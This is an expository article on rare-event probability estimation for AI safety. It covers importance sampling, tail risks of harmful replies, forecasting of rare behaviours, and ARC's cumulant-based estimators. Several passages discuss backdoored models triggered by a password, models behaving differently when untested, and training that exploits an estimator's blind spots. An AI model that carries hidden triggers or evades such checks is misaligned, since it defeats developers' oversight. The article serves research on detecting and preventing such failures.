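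The estimate depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Sampling each condition separately can't show whether they occur together, so the estimator needs information about how the model, the detector and the inputs produce the conditions. The Center imagines this information as an explanation in a formal language, perhaps as long as the list of the network's weights. It does not expect people to be able to read the explanation, which another algorithm would use to compute the estimate.

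### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

The best-established way to estimate rare events is importance sampling. Testers draw inputs from a different distribution Q, in which failures are more common, then give each failure less weight to make up for this:

P(failure) = average over x from Q of [ D(x)/Q(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise ].

For example, suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and only on inputs containing a certain word. Suppose also that one input in 10,000 contains the word, so the model fails on 1% of the inputs that contain it. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs with the word will see about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, because inputs with the word are 10,000 times more common in the test than in D, so the estimate is 100 × (1/10,000) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶. Random sampling would need about 100 million inputs to find as many failures.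 But if the model also fails on inputs without the word, this test will miss those failures.

A good Q is hard to find when failures are too rare to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used earlier, weaker versions of the same agent to learn where failures happen. They tested a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and a simulated car that had to avoid walls. After 300,000 practice episodes, the humanoid fell in only about one in 110,000 episodes. Its earlier versions had fallen far more often, so the team used records from training to build a network that predicts failure from the starting position.

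The tester draws many starting positions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk of failure, and repeats this until the agent fails. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for the car. The predictor can also supply Q for an estimate of the failure rate. Errors in the predictor make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, as long as every starting position has some chance of being selected.

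Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the weaker agents fail in similar ways to the final one. That is plausible for a robot that loses its balance, but much less so for a language model that learns to respond to a trigger late in training, because earlier versions of the model would not fail in that way.

### Rare replies to the same prompt

Language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by its probability, so a model that refuses a request once may comply on a later attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* measured this with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreaks. The table compares the reply produced by always choosing the most likely token with 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request.

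| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge classified replies as harmful or harmless, and its mistakes matter more as the number of replies grows. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000 harmless replies. The judge's error rate therefore limits how small a probability the method can measure.

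The team used importance sampling with an unsafe version of each model to avoid generating so many replies. They made the unsafe version by averaging the model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding the difference to its activations as it wrote, which made harmful replies more common. They then weighted each reply by the original model's probability of producing it, divided by the unsafe version's probability. Estimates from 1,000 of these replies closely matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

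Even innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to how the model will respond to the many versions that users type.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely a model would be to give a harmful reply to the worst prompt in a much larger set than the one they tested. They measured this probability for each prompt they tested, even if the model had never given a harmful reply to it. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way with the number of prompts.

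Under Jones and colleagues' rule, if p is the highest probability expected among n prompts, −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 10⁸ chance of a harmful reply, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and if it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a one in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a one in ten chance. Jones and colleagues fit the rule to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

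The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and the base models behind them. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

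Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful reply or keyword, which is quick to compute but is only a proxy for useful help. The forecasts also assume that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. If only a password can activate a model's backdoor, prompts without the password provide no information about it, so the trend cannot predict the failure. Developers can use these forecasts to decide whether a model needs more training, but the forecasts don't provide a new way to train it.

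### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling still has to find failures, so it has the same weakness as adversarial training. Developers who train a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate are in effect searching for failing inputs and training on them. Wu and Hilton therefore compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which does not require any failing inputs.

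The experiments used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of random tokens, such as fragments of Python code. The model "failed" when it gave the highest score to a particular token that it rarely chose. Each method could run the model about 65,536 times, which is usually too few for random sampling to produce even one failure.

Their main extrapolation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the activations just before the model's final step. It splits each input's activations into the part along a chosen direction, which pushes the model towards the target token, and the remainder. It then combines the first part from each input with the remainder from every other input. This turns 65,536 real inputs into about 4.3 billion synthetic combinations, and the estimated probability is the share that produce the target token. The method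 assumes that the two parts are independent, but its construction only guarantees that they are uncorrelated.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition, the method closest to the Center's ideas, did worse than two kinds of importance sampling, which search for failing inputs. One kind changed the frequency of each token separately and did best on the smallest model. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, guided by gradients, and did best on the larger ones. A simple extrapolation that fitted a normal distribution to the target token's score did only slightly better than guessing the same probability every time.

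Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because some probabilities are easy to estimate even though a search for examples must fail. If a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash. But the hash behaves like 256 random bits, so the probability of any particular value is about 2⁻²⁵⁶. By the same reasoning, a random text has about a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of activating Jane Street's network, or 3 in 10³⁹.

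### How the scoring changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a different scoring rule. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton had used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest events. To avoid infinite losses, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu object that developers would not know these probabilities for a real model. Their own loss is finite when the estimate is zero, and it lets the user choose how much more to penalise an underestimate than an overestimate.

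They also tried a new method that reaches a rare event in stages. If a tenth of the samples pass each stage, nine stages lead to an event with probability 10⁻⁹. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them drop back to an earlier stage. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

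These results make extrapolation look more promising than Wu and Hilton's ranking did, but they come from the same small models and single-token events. The new method also seriously underestimated some probabilities, because its assumed distribution of activations was wrong in the tails. Neither comparison tests training a model to lower the estimate. Such training could favour weights that cause the estimator to make similar underestimates, just as training on weak attacks can produce networks that defeat those attacks without being robust.

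### The matching sampling principle

The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team then turned to simpler networks with random weights and developed a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network, some algorithm that analyses how the network works can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling with the same computation.

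The algorithm G receives the network's weights θ, an explanation π of their structure, and a tolerance ε. Averaging the output over 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the output's variance. The algorithm must do at least as well,

( G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)] )² ≤ ε² · Var[M_θ(x)],

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The explanation can be no longer than some constant times the number of weights.

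An obvious way to cheat is to write the average output into the explanation. To prevent this, the Center gives the network a second input c, chosen at random after the explanation is written, and requires the inequality to hold on average over c. The explanation would then have to describe something general about the network.

The Center also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", a word it has not formally defined. Roughly, the algorithm must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the algorithm then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would give 100/2ⁿ unless it had an explanation of why the network outputs 1. The rule makes sense for a model that may behave differently when nobody is testing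 it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary network.

A small logic circuit shows how an explanation might improve a probability estimate. The circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both true and x₂ and x₃ are both true, where each variable is independently true half the time. Each pair is true with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives 1/16 for the whole circuit. The correct answer is 1/8, because both pairs contain x₂. An explanation that accounts for the shared variable corrects the estimate without any testing.

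An explanation is useful only if somebody can find it. In another version of the principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation as the network's weights change during training, taking at most a constant multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, the total computation would double, which the Center considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

### Propagating cumulants through a network

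The Center's most developed method follows the distribution of activations through the network one layer at a time. The simplest version treats each layer's activations as normally distributed and tracks only their means, variances and covariances. An attacker could choose the mean and covariance of the inputs to maximise the estimated probability of a violation, and training could then lower that estimate.

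This approximation can be very inaccurate for rare events. For example, a network might output ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent normal inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. Each ReLU has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34, so the output has a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68. A normal distribution with that mean and variance exceeds 5 about once in 5.6 million draws, but the real output exceeds 5 about once in 5,000. The gap arises because ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves a lopsided distribution with a much longer upper tail.

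Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, and higher orders capture finer features. All cumulants above the second order are zero for a normal distribution, so these higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from normal.

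Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track cumulants up to a chosen order K through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Their algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs. It uses exact formulas to update them after each multiplication by a weight matrix. For a function such as ReLU, it computes approximate cumulants by replacing the function with a polynomial approximation. It repeats these steps until it reaches the output, without running any inputs through the network.

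Cutting the approximation short adds little error for pairs of different neurons, because their covariances are small in a wide random network. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm handles these terms separately and more accurately. When Wu and colleagues removed this correction and a related one, widening the network no longer reduced the error.

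### What the theorem covers

Each run of a network with n neurons per layer takes about n² operations. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of about ε², so its total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches the same accuracy in time proportional to n/ε².

The theorem concerns networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. It also requires a fixed number of layers, a small enough error tolerance, and polynomial activation functions, although Wu and colleagues expect they can extend it to other functions. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so it does not cover trained networks or networks whose weights an attacker has chosen.

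In experiments on random ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current code spends most of its running time on steps that make up a small part of that count, so the gains are smaller in practice. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks.

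The method did especially well on rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the final layer of a network with four hidden layers so that it output 1 only when a value exceeded 3. They then compared their algorithm with random sampling that used about as much computation, which allowed 5,695 runs. Sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about one in 5,695. The new algorithm's error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it beat every other method they tried until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

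They also used the estimate to train a network, a method they call mechanistic distillation. A "student" network with eight neurons per layer learned to copy a random "teacher" with 16. They used gradient descent to reduce the estimated average difference between the two networks, without running any examples through them. The student learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples. This may be because the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins, so the guarantee on the estimates no longer holds.

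Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks using estimates that track only means and covariances. Mechanistic distillation was a first demonstration of training with higher-order cumulants. It showed that gradient descent can use estimates based on these cumulants, but the teacher and student had no rare failure to remove. The evidence that the method can estimate rare events and the evidence that it can train a network therefore come from separate experiments.

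### When layers repeat a calculation

A layer-by-layer estimate can be badly wrong when a network computes the same thing twice. In the Center's example, the first layer computes h(x), a scrambled function of the input x that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the output is always 1. But an estimator that can't account for how h(x) depends on x treats the two results as independent coin flips and estimates that they match half the time.

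The Center regards this as a fundamental flaw and thinks an estimator has to consider all the layers together. But if the estimator allows combinations of activations that no input can produce, a network that checks its own consistency will seem to fail those checks. If it allows only combinations that some input produces, it can report a risk only when it has in effect found a failing input, and the estimator was meant to avoid the need to find one. The Center tentatively proposes estimating from summary numbers such as cumulants, without requiring that any distribution could have those values.

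### Does the estimate cover the inputs that matter?

The attacker in the training scheme chooses the distribution D to make violations likely, whereas the theorems fix the distribution in advance as random bits or normally distributed numbers. An estimator can therefore meet the matching sampling principle and still be inaccurate on the distribution an attacker would choose. A failure may also depend on something that happens only in real use and that the developer never thought to include.

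The Center notes that a generative model can turn random bits into realistic inputs, and that the estimator can treat the generator and the model under test as one large network. This helps only if the generator gives the failing inputs a large enough probability, so somebody still has to build such a generator. The Center accepts that no estimator can be accurate for every context c, because c could be an arbitrary computer program, and calls this "too much to ask for". The problems it has solved are much simpler, such as estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of several random planes. It has no general solution when the planes tend to point in particular directions.

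Suppose a model misbehaves when given a prime factor of RSA-2048. If D is uniform over 1,024-bit strings, about one string in 10³⁰⁸ is a factor. Even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would then be far too small to influence training. Developers could lower the logarithm of the estimate instead, but then tiny errors in the estimator would matter as much as real risks. The Center says the attacker should be able to choose distributions that nobody can sample from, such as one in which the correct factors are common. Such a distribution would serve the same purpose as a pseudo-input, but the published theorems do not cover it.

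The probability of a failure is also harder to estimate on real data. Suppose a model misbehaves only on messages that are angry, written in legal language and about medicine. How often these features occur together depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer argues that developers can learn about the data by sampling, because nature has not been trained to fool them, and reserve mechanistic analysis for the model. This is sensible unless someone has poisoned the data. But if the combination is too rare to appear in the samples, extrapolating to it still requires assumptions about the data. Winer says the Center has spent very little time on this problem.

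### What if the detector is wrong?

The detector's errors affect this estimate as they affect adversarial training, but low probability estimation could make a weak detector more useful. If the detector would catch only one harmful plan in a trillion, ordinary testing would almost never produce a catch, but a good enough estimator could still estimate the small probability of one, and training could lower that probability.

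This fails if the model can produce harmful plans that the detector misses. To address this, the Center proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks safe for an unusual reason. Training would then lower the probability that either the ordinary detector or the anomaly detector flags an output. However, Winer writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. The Center has mostly set it aside.

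### Can anyone find the explanations?

Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, so the Center cannot hope for an estimator that is always accurate, but it argues that a reasonable estimate is often possible. For example, if a logical formula has 100 random clauses, and a random assignment satisfies each with probability 7/8, then treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million, that all of them hold. This is the correct average over random formulas, even though the probability for a particular formula may be infeasible to compute.

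If training has selected a formula because it has many solutions, the estimate will be wrong. But in that case some information led training to that formula, and the Center hopes to give the estimator the same information. It proposes the same approach to obfuscation, which can hide how a finished program works from anyone who examines it. An algorithm that runs alongside training would add each new piece of structure to the explanation as the model learned it, before later changes could obscure it.

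Only someone who can observe the training can give this reply. A company that downloads a model's weights has no record of the training, and a dishonest trainer would have no reason to provide an accurate one. Wu and colleagues also expect that estimating the behaviour of an adversarially chosen network will require access to the process that chose it. For developers who train their own models, the reply is coherent but almost untested. Winer admits that the Center does not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which an algorithm has to find and use structure. Its networks with random weights have no learned structure to explain.

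In *Returning to ARC* (2026), which explains his return to lead the Center, Christiano argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation. He thinks trained networks are probably no different except in size, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation will take only about as much effort as training the network. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the Center will know within 6 to 12 months.
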